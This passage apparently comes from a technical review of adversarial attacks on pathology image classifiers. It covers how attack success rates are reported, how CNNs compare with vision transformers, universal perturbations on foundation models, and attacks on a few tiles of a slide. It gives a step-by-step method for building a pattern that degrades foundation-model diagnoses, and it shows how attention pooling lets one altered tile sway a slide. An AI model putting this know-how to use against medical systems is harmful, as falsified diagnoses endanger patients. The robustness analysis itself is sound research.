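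The table would then report change rates for FGSM and PGD but flip rates for Square, FAB and AutoAttack, even if the researchers scored every attack by the same rule. This could also explain why AutoAttack succeeded slightly less often than PGD against ResNet at the three small strengths. At ε = 0.0015, AutoAttack succeeded on 219 tiles and PGD on 226, and PGD may have moved the seven extra tiles from one wrong subtype to the other.

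A tile accuracy of about 55% is compatible with a patient-level AUROC of 0.960. The tiles carry weak labels, and a random tile may contain no tumour. Suppose each of a patient's 100 tiles had an independent 55% chance of being classified correctly, with the errors split evenly between the other two subtypes. The true subtype would get 55 tiles on average and each wrong one 22.5, so a vote among the tiles would almost always pick the true subtype. Real tiles from one slide are not independent, and the pipeline averages scores instead of counting votes, but averaging still cancels many of the errors.

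The explanation is inferred from the printed rates alone, not from the supplement or the released code (KatherLab/pathology_adversarial). The article does not report the networks' accuracy on the unaltered tiles. Running the three original networks on those tiles would confirm or refute the explanation, which predicts exactly 247, 261 and 251 correct answers.

If it is right, AutoAttack's conditional flip rates are much higher than the published ASRs:

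| ε | ResNet, of 247 correct tiles | BiT, of 261 | ViT, of 251 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 61 (25%) | 89 (34%) | 9 (4%) |
| 0.00075 | 149 (60%) | 200 (77%) | 29 (12%) |
| 0.0015 | 219 (89%) | 256 (98%) | 60 (24%) |

If the published attack success rates are shares of all 450 tiles, ResNet classified only 28 tiles correctly under attack at ε = 0.0015, BiT only 5, and ViT 191. ResNet's published rate of 48.67% could wrongly suggest that it withstood about half of the attacks. Its rate is 3.7 times ViT's whether the rates are calculated over all tiles or only over those classified correctly before the attack, because the two networks have very similar clean accuracies.

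The same correction isn't possible for FGSM or PGD, because the table doesn't show how many of the tiles they changed were already misclassified.

The recalculated rates also show why testing at one attack strength is not enough. The three networks look equally weak at ε = 0.1 but very different at 0.0015. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* recommends plotting the success rate against ε as a curve. On that curve, ResNet and BiT would reach the point of misclassifying half of the tiles they originally got right somewhere between 0.00025 and 0.00075. ViT would reach it between 0.0015 and 0.1, a range too wide to show how much stronger an attack it can withstand than the other two.

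### AdvDrop's separate scale

AdvDrop's setting limits the coarseness of its rounding, so its rates need a table of their own:

| AdvDrop setting | ResNet | BiT | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 68.67% | 63.11% | 61.56% |
| 40 | 67.56% | 68.44% | 45.11% |
| 60 | 55.78% | 70.00% | 45.11% |

As the setting rises, the number of tiles attacked successfully falls from 309 to 251 for ResNet and from 277 to 203 for ViT. The tiles were the same at every setting, so chance in choosing them cannot explain the drop.

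The rate may fall at higher settings because the searches were incomplete, but the way successes are counted may also contribute. If ResNet classified only 247 tiles correctly before the attack, at least 62 of AdvDrop's 309 successes at the lowest setting were on tiles that were already misclassified. For example, ResNet might label a clear cell tile papillary before the attack. If a setting of 20 changes the label to chromophobe and a setting of 60 leaves it at papillary, the rate falls even though the tile is misclassified throughout. A falling rate therefore does not show that the stronger setting did less damage.

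### Choosing the tiles

Random tiles, like those in the kidney experiment, represent what the pipeline normally processes, including normal tissue on a slide labelled as cancer. But the starting accuracy on them may be low, which makes the choice of denominator important.

A sample of the highest-scoring tiles would give a different ASR. In the linear classifier used earlier to explain FGSM, an attack with ε = 0.0015 moves every score by 2.26, so it flips all correct tiles that score below 2.26 and no others. If half of the correct tiles in a random sample score below that value, the conditional flip rate is 50%. The same attack on the same classifier has a rate of zero if a researcher picks only tiles that score above 3. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues used the 150 highest-scoring tiles for a separate analysis of how attacks move tiles in the networks' feature space, so its results do not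 describe the random tiles in the ASR table.

Researchers can also restrict the sample to tiles that the network classifies correctly, which makes the flip rate and the conditional flip rate the same. But ResNet's 247 correct tiles and ViT's 251 would then overlap only in part, and one set might contain more tiles near the decision boundary. Using only tiles that both networks classify correctly gives them a common sample, though it leaves out the difficult tiles on which they disagree. The one-pixel experiment by Korpihalkola and colleagues also left out correct but uncertain tiles, so its rates do not apply to borderline cases.

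An attacker can choose which tiles to alter. In *The Butterfly Effect in Pathology*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2025) altered a selected 0.1% of the tiles on each slide, and whole-slide accuracy fell by up to 20%. A tile-level ASR cannot predict this loss, because it depends on which tiles the attacker alters and how the network combines tiles.

### Sampling error

If the 450 tiles were independent, the standard error of a rate p would be √(p(1 − p)/450). For AutoAttack at ε = 0.0015, this gives a 95% interval of about 44% to 53% for ResNet's published rate and 10% to 16% for ViT's. The lowest rate in the table, 0.6%, is probably three tiles, with a 95% interval of about 0.1% to 1.9%.

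Tiles from one slide are not independent, so if an attack succeeds on one of them it is more likely to succeed on the others. A standard correction divides the number of tiles by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of tiles from each slide. The correlation ρ is 0 if success on one tile says nothing about another tile from the same slide, and 1 if all the tiles from a slide succeed or fail together. Take an invented ρ of 0.3. If the 450 tiles came from 225 slides, two from each, they would carry as much information as 346 independent tiles. If they came from nine slides, 50 from each, they would be worth only 29.

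A random draw from all 249 Aachen patients would be much closer to the case with 225 slides, but the article does not report how many patients the tiles came from. Its ASR table also has no confidence intervals. Resampling whole patients instead of single tiles would give intervals that account for the correlation between tiles from the same patient.

Because all three networks received the same tiles, a comparison between two of them should count the tiles on which the attack changed only one network's prediction. PGD at ε = 0.0015 changed ResNet's prediction on 226 tiles and BiT's on 205, a difference of 21. If the tiles are independent, the standard error of this difference is roughly the square root of that count. The published totals are consistent with a count of either 41 or 221. A count of 41 would give a standard error of 6.4 and make the difference convincing, while a count of 221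 would give 14.9, and the difference could easily be chance.

The difference between ResNet and ViT under AutoAttack is much less likely to be due to chance. The attack succeeded on 219 tiles for ResNet and 60 for ViT, a difference of more than nine standard errors even if it never succeeded on the same tile for both networks. Strong correlation within slides would reduce this margin, and the result still covers only one trained network of each kind and slides from one hospital.

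### What a report of ASR should state

A report of attack success rate should first give the formula and say whether the attack included tiles that were already misclassified. It should also give clean accuracy on the same tiles so that readers can convert a flip rate into a conditional one. Accuracy after the attack is also useful, but its definition should likewise specify which tiles were attacked. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* measures it by attacking only the images that were initially classified correctly. In the example with 100 tiles, that method gives 28%, while attacking every tile gives 31% because three of the misclassified tiles become correct.

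Readers also need to know:

- how many tiles, slides and patients the researchers used, how they chose the tiles, and how many came from each class;
- the attack strength with its pixel scale, the number of steps or queries, and results at enough strengths to draw a curve;
- how many separately trained networks the rate covers, with an interval that allows for several tiles from one patient.

When researchers run several attacks, they should also record each attack's result on every tile. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) advises counting an image as a failure if any attack succeeds on it, because the success rates of individual attacks can rank two networks in opposite orders. At ε = 0.0015, for example, FAB succeeded on more tiles against BiT than against ResNet (254 compared with 200), while Square succeeded on more against ResNet than against BiT (108 compared with 71).

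## Convolutional networks compared with vision transformers

At the three smallest attack strengths, every attack on the 450 Aachen tiles succeeded less often against the ViT than against either CNN. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues conclude from this and their patient-level results that ViTs are "orders of magnitude more robust" than CNNs, and they recommend ViTs for the large-scale rollout of pathology classifiers. Whether that advice is sound depends on how large the difference is and whether the transformer architecture causes it.

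### Patient-level results

Without an attack, the two networks were equally good at the kidney task (p = 0.98). Under PGD their mean AUROCs at Aachen moved apart:

| PGD strength ε (0 to 1 scale) | ResNet | ViT | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.960 | 0.958 | 0.98 |
| 0.00025 | 0.919 | 0.944 | 0.06 |
| 0.00075 | 0.749 | 0.908 | 0.04 |
| 0.0015 | 0.429 | 0.827 | 0.01 |

The strongest of these attacks lowered ResNet's AUROC by 0.531 and the ViT's by 0.131, though it still raised the ViT's share of wrongly ordered pairs from 4.2% to 17.3%. On the stomach slides from Bern, the ViT had a slightly lower clean AUROC than ResNet (0.768 compared with 0.782) but was again more robust to the attacks at all three strengths (p ≤ 0.01 for each).

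The p-values come from unpaired t-tests on the results of five training runs, with no correction for multiple testing. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues describe the kidney ViT as significantly more robust at every strength, although a p-value of 0.06 is above the usual cut-off of 0.05. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the cut-off by the number of tests, would lower it to about 0.017 for the three kidney comparisons under attack, and only the result at ε = 0.0015 would remain significant.

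These p-values also imply that the five ResNets differed widely in how well they withstood the same attack, although their accuracy on clean slides was almost the same. The mean AUROCs at ε = 0.0015 differ by 0.398, which would give a p-value far below 0.01 if each network's five runs had produced similar results. The ViT's runs did, with a standard deviation of 0.032. For the p-value to be about 0.01, ResNet's standard deviation must have been roughly 0.15 to 0.3, compared with 0.009 on clean slides. This variation makes the tile rates less certain, because they probably cover only one trained network of each kind.

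### How much more robust

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so "orders of magnitude" suggests a factor of at least a hundred. Dividing ResNet's published attack success rate by the ViT's gives much smaller numbers:

| Attack | ε = 0.00025 | ε = 0.00075 | ε = 0.0015 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 6.0 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| PGD | 6.5 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| Square | 9.6 | 6.8 | 7.7 | 1.0 |
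| FAB | 6.3 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| AutoAttack | 6.8 | 5.1 | 3.7 | 1.0 |

At the three small strengths, the ratio of ResNet's attack success rate to the ViT's ranged from about 3.5 to just under 10. The highest value is the least reliable, because Square succeeded on only about three ViT tiles at ε = 0.00025, and one tile more or less would change the ratio considerably. At ε = 0.1 the ViT had no real advantage. Its advantage was also small under AdvDrop, where ResNet's rate was 1.1 to 1.5 times as high.

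A ratio of success rates is an awkward measure of robustness because it has to shrink as both networks approach complete failure. Robustness can also be compared by how much stronger an attack on the ViT must be to succeed as often as it does on ResNet. PGD changed ResNet's prediction on 65 tiles at ε = 0.00025 and the ViT's on 65 tiles at ε = 0.0015, so it needed six times the strength against the ViT. FGSM, FAB and AutoAttack also needed about six times the strength.

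The factor appears smaller in the patient-level results. The ResNet's AUROC fell by 0.041 at ε = 0.00025, and the ViT's fell by 0.050 at ε = 0.00075, so the ViT withstood attacks a little less than three times as strong. The patient-level results average over five training runs, and the ResNet used for the tile rates may have been one of the more fragile ones. By either measure, the difference is less than tenfold but large enough to matter.

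### Gradients, features and heat maps

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues looked inside the networks for an explanation. They found that gradients were consistently smaller in the ViT than in ResNet. For a small perturbation, the most an attacker can add to the loss is approximately

ε · ‖∇ₓ l(f(x), y)‖₁,

the attack strength multiplied by the sum of the absolute gradient entries. If one network's gradients are a sixth the size of another's, the attacker needs six times the ε to raise the loss by the same amount.

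Small gradients do not prove robustness, however, because they also depend on the network's confidence. Suppose a two-class classifier gives a tile a score of 2.2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.90 for the true class. Doubling all the classifier's scores raises that probability to 0.99 and cuts the loss gradient to about a quarter of its size. The decision boundary does not move, so the tile is as easy to misclassify as before. In extreme cases, high confidence causes gradient masking, which stalls PGD.

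Gradient masking does not seem to explain the ViT's results. At ε = 0.0015, Square, which needs no gradients, succeeded on 14 ViT tiles and 108 ResNet tiles, while the gradient-based FAB succeeded on 54 and 200. At ε = 0.1, FAB changed 248 of the ViT's predictions, nearly all of the about 251 that were probably correct before the attack. The ViT's gradients were therefore good enough to guide an attack once ε was large enough.

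The perturbations also looked different. Those computed for the ViT lined up with the grid of squares into which it divides a tile, while those for ResNet showed no such order. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues infer that a ViT's features hold less information about fine details such as lines and edges, which would make it less sensitive to fine-grained changes. The grid is weak evidence for this, because *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar grid in a perturbation that defeated ViT-based foundation models, and lists the division into squares among the weaknesses it exploited. A more direct test would limit the attacker to either coarse or fine patterns and compare the two networks under each.

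Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues also compared the features in the networks' deep layers, a list of 2,048 numbers per tile for ResNet and 768 for the ViT. They reduced each list to two numbers by principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. On the 150 highest-scoring tiles, the ViT's classes formed tighter clusters than ResNet's, with centres farther apart, and an attack disrupted the ViT's clusters less.

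Wide gaps between classes may well help a network resist an attack, but a network with wide gaps can still be fragile if tiny changes to the pixels move its features a long way. On the stomach slides, the ViT's clusters were more clearly separated than ResNet's although its AUROC was slightly lower, so cluster separation in selected tiles does not track even ordinary accuracy. The disruption of clusters after an attack explains less than the clean clusters do, because a tile cannot change class unless its features move. A network that misclassifies more tiles under attack will therefore usually show more disrupted clusters.

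The heat-map comparison has the same problem, because it uses the same ε for both models, and at that ε the attack changed far more of ResNet's predictions. Grad-CAM uses gradients to shade the regions of an image that matter most to a prediction. On clean tiles, it tended to shade one region for ResNet and several for the ViT. Under attack, ResNet's shading spread over much larger and possibly irrelevant areas, while the ViT's did not visibly change. But a map will often look different when the prediction changes, so it would be fairer to compare ResNet's maps at ε = 0.00025 with the ViT's at ε = 0.0015, where PGD succeeded equally often. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues say only that the ViT's robustness is "associated with" better-separated classes and a steadier focus.

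### BiT as a control

The ViT differed from ResNet in architecture, but it also had more parameters and had been pretrained on a larger set of images. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues added BiT, which they describe as a CNN with both advantages, to test whether either could explain the result.

BiT was no more robust than ResNet overall. In the 15 comparisons at the three small attack strengths, attacks succeeded more often against BiT than against ResNet in nine, less often in five and equally often in one. BiT did better against Square and worse against FAB and AutoAttack. So more pretraining data does not automatically make a CNN resistant to attack.

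The control is weaker evidence about the effect of size, because BiT networks with 50 layers come in different widths. *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022) lists one with 25 million parameters and another with 217 million. ResNet50 also has about 25 million, so if the kidney experiment used the narrower BiT, it did not test the effect of size. Pinto and colleagues warn against using parameter counts to compare what networks can do. For example, the transformers ViT-L/32 and ViT-L/16 have almost the same number of parameters, but ViT-L/32 needs only about a quarter of the computation and is less accurate.

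ViTs and CNNs perfectly matched on size and data would still differ in other ways. Researchers usually train them with different optimisers, the rules for adjusting the weights, and with different ways of varying the training images. The networks also use different activation functions, the simple curves that each layer applies to its results. Comparing one ViT with two CNNs cannot show which of these differences produced the robustness.

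### Comparisons with matched training

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) tried to separate these influences using ImageNet photographs. They criticised earlier work for comparing ResNet-50 with ViT-B, a transformer with about 86 million parameters. The kidney experiment may have used the same pairing, because it used 768 features, the number a ViT-B produces.

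An ImageNet comparison paired ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a small transformer of about 22 million parameters. Both trained only on ImageNet, for 100 passes through the data, and reached clean accuracies of 76.9% and 76.8%. Under AutoAttack at ε = 0.001, ResNet-50 classified 17.8% of the photographs correctly and DeiT-S 22.1%, so the attack overturned 77% of ResNet-50's correct answers and 71% of DeiT-S's. In the kidney experiment, where the attack strength was only 1.5 times as large, the estimated shares of correct answers overturned were 89% for ResNet and 24% for the ViT. At ε = 4/255, or about 0.016, neither ImageNet network classified any photographs correctly.

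The ImageNet result does not overturn the kidney result because the tasks are too different. A classifier with 1,000 classes has many more boundaries near each image than one with three. The ImageNet result does show that a transformer's advantage can be very small when the networks are similar in size and accuracy. Their training still differed, however, since each network kept its usual optimiser and only DeiT-S trained on heavily altered images.

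Bai and colleagues then changed one ingredient at a time. In adversarially trained networks, the activation function made the difference. ResNet-50 normally uses ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and so has a sharp corner there. Transformers normally use GELU, a smooth curve of similar shape. The attack strength in these tests was 4/255:

| Network | Activation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
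|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50% | 35.50% |

Replacing ReLU with GELU in the convolutional network removed the transformer's entire lead of nine percentage points, although GELU is unrelated to attention. The kidney ViT's lead also disappeared after adversarial training. Under the strongest PGD attack, the patient-level AUROC was then 0.932 for ResNet and 0.906 for the ViT.

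Those results are for adversarially trained networks, whereas the claim about ViTs concerns ordinary ones. In a second experiment, Bai and colleagues used ordinary training and a different attack, which pastes four textured patches over up to 10% of a photograph. DeiT-S classified 47.7% of the attacked photographs correctly and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. The researchers suspected that the difference came from CutMix, a technique used to train DeiT-S that pastes part of one training image into another. When they trained ResNet-50 with CutMix, its accuracy under attack rose to 49.1%. Adding a second technique raised it to 52.4%, higher than the transformer's, which indicates that DeiT-S's advantage came from its training images rather than its architecture.

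Patches are very different from the faint changes in the kidney experiment, so CutMix may not explain the kidney ViT's robustness. But Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues report no experiment in which a CNN had the ViT's training methods or activation function, and either could have contributed.

Training both networks with the same recipe can put one at a disadvantage. When Bai and colleagues gave DeiT-S the standard CNN recipe during adversarial training, its clean accuracy dropped by 6.6 percentage points and its accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack dropped by 8.4. When they gave ResNet-50 the transformer's optimiser, adversarial training collapsed. Pinto and colleagues therefore kept each network's usual recipe and compared the best available versions. That approach suits a hospital choosing between finished products, but a researcher cannot use it to determine whether attention makes a network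 robust.

Bai and colleagues did find a lasting advantage for transformers on images altered by ordinary changes rather than attacks. On a set of difficult natural photographs, DeiT-S scored 12.2%, while ResNet-50 scored 6.3% even with the best training recipe they found. Later work narrowed the gap by redesigning the CNNs. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) reports that CNNs with design elements borrowed from transformers can outperform transformers on images that differ from the training data. Pinto and colleagues included ConvNeXt, another such CNN, and found no clear winner across tests of shifted images, confidence and the detection of unfamiliar images. None of these tests involved an adversarial attack, so they are more relevant to site shift than to the kidney ViT's resistance to PGD.

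An experiment by Pinto and colleagues resembles the problem of hospital signatures. They joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph so that either part alone identified the class, and fine-tuned networks on the pairs. Accuracy stayed above 95% for every network when they swapped the photographs at random, but fell to about 50%, the level of guessing, when they swapped the digits. Both transformers and CNNs had learned the digit, the simpler clue, and ignored the photograph. A ViT trained on data in which hospital and diagnosis are correlated could just as easily learn the shade of the stain.

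### Larger perturbations

Most pathology foundation models are now based on ViTs, and attacks can defeat these models too. Wang and colleagues added one fixed pattern to tissue tiles of nine classes, and the accuracy of a classifier built on UNI2-h, a ViT-based foundation model, fell from 97.37% to 12.27%, which is close to chance.

This need not conflict with the 2022 results. The pattern could change a pixel value by up to 20 on the 0 to 255 scale, or about 0.078 on the 0 to 1 scale. If Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues used the 0 to 1 scale, as seems likely from their values, this limit is about fifty times their attack strength of 0.0015 and close to their largest strength of 0.1, at which every attack in the ratio table succeeded on more than half of the ViT's tiles.

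Wang and colleagues computed the pattern on a ViT, but it also lowered the accuracy of two pathology CNNs, KimiaNet and CSCO, when applied to them unchanged. On a collection of lung and colon tiles, KimiaNet's accuracy fell from 92.75% to 46.89% and CSCO's from 83.14% to 20.01%. These figures do not show which architecture is more robust, because a pattern computed on a CNN might have hurt CNNs more and ViTs less.

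The ranking can reverse with other kinds of image changes. In tests of two ResNets and two transformers on CAMELYON17 slides, the transformers were more sensitive to structured changes.

The kidney and stomach experiments therefore support only the narrower claim that this ViT withstood these attacks better than the CNNs did when no pixel value changed by more than 0.0015. They do not establish the 2022 paper's claim that ViTs provide "inherent protection", because an attacker can make larger changes.

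## Reused patterns and attacks on a few tiles of a slide

Most of the attacks described so far require a new perturbation for every tile. At the speed Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues measured for PGD on ResNet, attacking all 9,500 tiles of a large section would take more than six hours. An attacker can avoid most of this computation by altering only a few tiles of each slide, or by adding one fixed pattern, called a universal perturbation, to many tiles. A universal perturbation doesn't depend on the image it is added to, so the attacker can prepare it before the patient's slide exists.

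### One pattern for all tumour tiles

In 2021, Foote and colleagues made a universal pattern to attack their breast tumour detector, a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The dataset had 2,035 tiles, 1,157 with tumour cells and 878 without. Over five runs of three-fold cross-validation, the detector's accuracy averaged 89% and its AUROC 0.96.

Attacks tailored to single tiles succeeded every time, even when they could change each pixel value by at most 0.5 (evidently on the 0 to 255 scale), and even when they could alter only 20% of the pixels.

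For the universal pattern, the researchers looked for the one change δ that most increases the total loss over the training tiles:

max over δ of Σᵢ l(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ).

They used only tumour tiles and updated the pattern after each one. The finished pattern flipped the prediction on 619 of 702 training tiles (88.2%) and on 319 of the 376 tumour tiles in the test set that the network had classified correctly (84.8%). They give no size limit for this pattern, though they saw no structural changes in the altered tiles.

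A linear classifier shows how one pattern can work on so many images. If the tumour score is s(x) = w·x + b, then

s(x + δ) = s(x) + w·δ.

In a linear classifier, a perturbation δ shifts the score by w·δ on every tile, so the best perturbation for one tumour tile is the best for all of them. In a deep network, the gradient differs between tiles, so a fixed pattern is a compromise. This is consistent with the lower success rate of Foote and colleagues' universal pattern.

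In the linear case, a pattern that lowers every tumour score pushes normal tiles further onto the correct side of the boundary, so the 84.8% is not a success rate for tumour and normal tiles together. If the pattern flipped no normal tiles, its success rate over all correctly classified test tiles would be a little over half, though this would not matter to an attacker who only wanted to hide tumours.

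### Distorting a foundation model's features

Foote and colleagues needed labelled tiles and access to the finished classifier to calculate their pattern. Wang and colleagues instead attacked the frozen foundation model that calculates a classifier's input features. Their pattern pushes those features away from their clean values, so it can disrupt any classifier that uses them.

They measured the change by cosine similarity. For a clean feature list a and an attacked list b,

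cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For example, (3, 4) and (4, −3) have the same length but a similarity of 0. The search for the pattern needs no diagnostic labels:

1. Start with a blank pattern of 224 by 224 pixels, divided into 256 squares.
2. Choose 130 of the squares at random and use only those parts of the pattern for this step.
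3. Add them to five tiles, and run the clean and altered tiles through the foundation model.
4. Adjust the pattern to make the two sets of features less similar, ignoring the part of the gradient that comes from the attention operations.
5. Bring any value that has moved beyond ±20 on the 0 to 255 scale back to that limit.

Wang and colleagues repeated these steps for ten passes through 900 tiles, 100 from each of nine tissue classes. The 1,800 updates took about 13 minutes on one graphics card. Using the full set of 100,000 tiles gave no significant improvement. The random squares and the omission of attention gradients keep the pattern from fitting one model too closely. Without these measures, the pattern was more effective against the model used to make it but less effective against other models.

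For the test, the researchers added the finished pattern to new tiles of bowel tissue. Each foundation model had its own linear classifier, which they had trained on clean features and did not change. The pattern came from UNI2-h alone:

| Foundation model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h | 97.37% | 12.27% |
| Virchow2 | 97.23% | 25.52% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 96.42% | 48.69% |
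| CONCH | 95.6% | 78.9% |

Random noise within the same limit had almost no effect on the seven main models, so the pattern's structure caused the damage. Many of its details look like dark, scattered cell nuclei. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models respond to these as if they were real nuclei, which matter in nearly every diagnosis. The pattern did less damage on images of smooth muscle, which has a more uniform texture.

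### Tailored, class-specific and universal patterns

Wang and colleagues also made patterns for single tiles and for whole tissue classes. With UNI2-h, the accuracies were:

| Pattern | On the tiles used to make it | On new tiles |
|---|---|---|
| For one tile | 0.00% | 95.00% |
| For one tissue class | 1.42% | 29.80% |
| Universal | 14.10% | 12.27% |

A pattern made for one tile is very effective at fooling the classifier on that tile but has little effect on other tiles. Foote and colleagues' pattern is class-specific under this classification, because they made it from tumour tiles and tested it on tumour tiles.

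The universal pattern may have worked better on new tiles partly because it was made with a different objective, and not only because it was made from more varied tiles. It was made to distort the features, while the tile and class patterns were made to increase the linear classifier's loss. When Wang and colleagues made a universal pattern with the classifier's loss, it was less effective. A class-specific pattern made to distort the features might therefore do better than the one in the table.

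The number of search steps also affects how much damage an attack does. A single FGSM step, calculated separately for each tile, lowered UNI2-h's accuracy only to 67.2%, far less damage than the universal pattern did after 1,800 updates. *HERO* (2026), which introduces another pathology foundation model, reports a tailored PGD attack with five steps. Every model tested lost at least 31% of its F1 score, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and HERO lost 44.5%. Wang and colleagues used 100 steps for their tailored patterns, so the smaller losses in *HERO* do not show that the models tested there are safer.

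### Transfer across images, datasets, models and hospitals

An attack transfers if it works on something the attacker didn't use to make it. The evidence is strongest for transfer to new images of the same kind. Foote and colleagues' pattern worked on test tiles that were not used to make it. Wang and colleagues tested theirs on tiles from 50 patients whose images were not used to make the pattern.

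Transfer to another dataset is harder, because the tissue, staining and scanning may all differ. Wang and colleagues added the pattern they had made from bowel tissue, unchanged, to TCGA tiles from six types of tumour. Accuracy fell by 16.1% to 51.6%, depending on the foundation model. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reported a drop of about 20% across all the models.

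In a transfer attack, the attacker has never had access to the target model's parameters. The pattern built on UNI2-h worked much better on Virchow2 than on Prov-GigaPath or CONCH, so success on one unseen model does not predict the damage to another. In Wang and colleagues' tests, switching between several source models every eight updates made the damage more even across unseen models but reduced the damage to each source model.

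The tests on two CNNs changed both the model and the dataset:

| CNN | Tiles | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| KimiaNet | LC25000, lung and colon | 92.75% | 46.89% |
| CSCO | LC25000, lung and colon | 83.14% | 20.01% |
| KimiaNet | TCGA, six tumour types | 87.21% | 57.51% |
| CSCO | TCGA, six tumour types | 51.03% | 11.59% |

CSCO's 20.01% on LC25000 is almost exactly what a classifier would score by giving every tile the same label, because the dataset has five classes of equal size. On the TCGA tiles, CSCO was right only about half the time before the attack, so its accuracy had less room to fall.

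None of these tests measures transfer between hospitals as the TCGA and Aachen experiment did. The pattern worked on images from other laboratories, but Wang and colleagues trained a new linear classifier for each combination of model and dataset, so every classifier was tested on the kind of tiles it had learned from. To measure transfer between hospitals, researchers would need to train a classifier and make a pattern using images from hospital A, then measure the classifier's accuracy with and without the pattern on images from hospitals A and B.

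The pattern covers exactly one tile, and Wang and colleagues added it after cutting the slide into tiles. An attacker who alters a stored slide must know where the hospital's software will cut it and at what magnification. If the cuts fall elsewhere, each tile receives pieces of neighbouring copies of the pattern, and the pattern's grid may no longer line up with the squares into which the ViT divides each tile. Testing shifted copies of the pattern would show how much misalignment affects the attack.

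### How many tiles it takes to change an average

Tile accuracy doesn't determine what happens to a slide, because the classifier still has to combine the tiles. Take a two-class classifier that averages the scores of 100 tiles and calls the slide positive if the average is at least 0.5. Suppose every tile scores 0.7, and an attack can send any tile's score to 0. After the attack has changed k tiles, the slide's score is

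0.7 × (100 − k) / 100.

The score is 0.504 with 28 altered tiles and 0.497 with 29, so the attacker has to alter 29. That number would be 10 if every tile scored 0.55, and 45 if every tile scored 0.9. With a weaker attack that lowers each altered tile's score only from 0.7 to 0.4, the attacker has to alter 67 tiles.

The pipeline Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues used makes the attack harder because it draws its 100 tiles at random. An attacker who alters the slide before the draw can't know which tiles it will include. If the attacker alters 29% of all tiles, the sample will contain at least 29 altered ones only slightly more than half the time. Altering 40% raises the chance to about 99%, but on a slide with 9,500 tiles that means changing 3,800. With a universal pattern, altering that many tiles takes little computation.

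### Learned weights

Many newer classifiers do not give every tile the same influence. According to *ReaMIL* (2026), attention-based pooling has become the standard way to combine tiles. The aggregator gives tile n, which has the features hₙ, a relevance score eₙ, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

aₙ = exp(eₙ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ).

The slide's features are then the weighted average z = Σₙ aₙhₙ, from which a final layer makes the prediction.

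These weights can be very uneven. *Attention-Challenging Multiple Instance Learning for Whole Slide Image Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) examined ABMIL, a common attention aggregator, on three slide datasets. In each dataset, the ten tiles with the largest weights received more than 0.85 of the total weight. Suppose those ten tiles share 0.85 equally and, as before, every tile scores 0.7. Lowering the scores of four of them to 0 would reduce the weighted average to about 0.46, so the attacker would need four tiles instead of 29. Real aggregators combine tile features rather than scores, but uneven weights have a similar effect.

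An attacker with access to the aggregator can look up the weight it gives each tile. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Vulnerabilities of Multi-Instance Learning to Adversarial Perturbations*, used weights in a similar way to attack classifiers of collections of ordinary images. One version of their attack computes a perturbation from the gradient of only the most heavily weighted image in the collection, then adds it to every image. Yao's attack on a few tiles of each lung cancer slide also targeted a classifier with learned tile weights.

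The attacker doesn't even have to find an important tile, because the weight depends on the tile's own features. Take a slide with 1,000 tiles that all have a relevance score of 0, so each has a weight of 0.001. If an attack raises one tile's relevance score to 7, its weight becomes

exp(7) / (exp(7) + 999) ≈ 0.52.

One altered tile now has more influence than the other 999 combined. *SCALE* (2026) uses attention weights to measure each tile's contribution to the slide's prediction. That is reasonable for an unaltered slide, but an attack on a tile with a small weight there may still do harm.

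### One random tile per slide

Liu and colleagues tested how much damage an attack on a single tile can do. They attacked CHIEF, PRISM and TITAN, three foundation models that include a pretrained aggregator and turn a whole slide into one list of features. They assumed that the attacker has the complete foundation model but knows nothing about the classifier that uses its features, including which diagnosis it makes. The attack therefore maximises the mean squared difference between the slide's clean features z and its attacked features ẑ.

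They attacked 300 slides for each of six tasks. From every slide they chose one tile at random, about 0.1% of the total, and repeated the experiment four times. The stated attack strength was 4/255, about ten times the 0.0015 of the kidney experiment. A small neural network, trained by cross-validation within each dataset, made the diagnosis, so no task had an external test. These are the accuracies before and after an FGSM attack on one tile:

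| Task | CHIEF | PRISM | TITAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, oestrogen receptor status | 87.63% → 87.46% | 83.28% → 57.11% | 85.62% → 80.18% |
| Kidney cancer subtype | 96.39% → 93.64% | 89.95% → 44.42% | 94.50% → 79.12% |
| Lung cancer subtype | 93.14% → 92.27% | 93.06% → 54.51% | 96.18% → 85.33% |
| Lymph nodes, tumour detection | 84.31% → 51.34% | 95.30% → 45.39% | 98.32% → 41.78% |
| Brain tumour type, 12 classes | 90.58% → 86.04% | 89.90% → 28.25% | 95.89% → 66.61% |
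| Brain tumour, IDH mutation | 91.05% → 89.63% | 88.63% → 51.51% | 91.97% → 84.45% |

The abstract reports accuracy losses of up to 20%, but PRISM's accuracy fell by 61.65 percentage points on the brain tumour types. Even on lymph nodes, an example used in the text for the 20% loss, all three models lost more than 30 points under FGSM.

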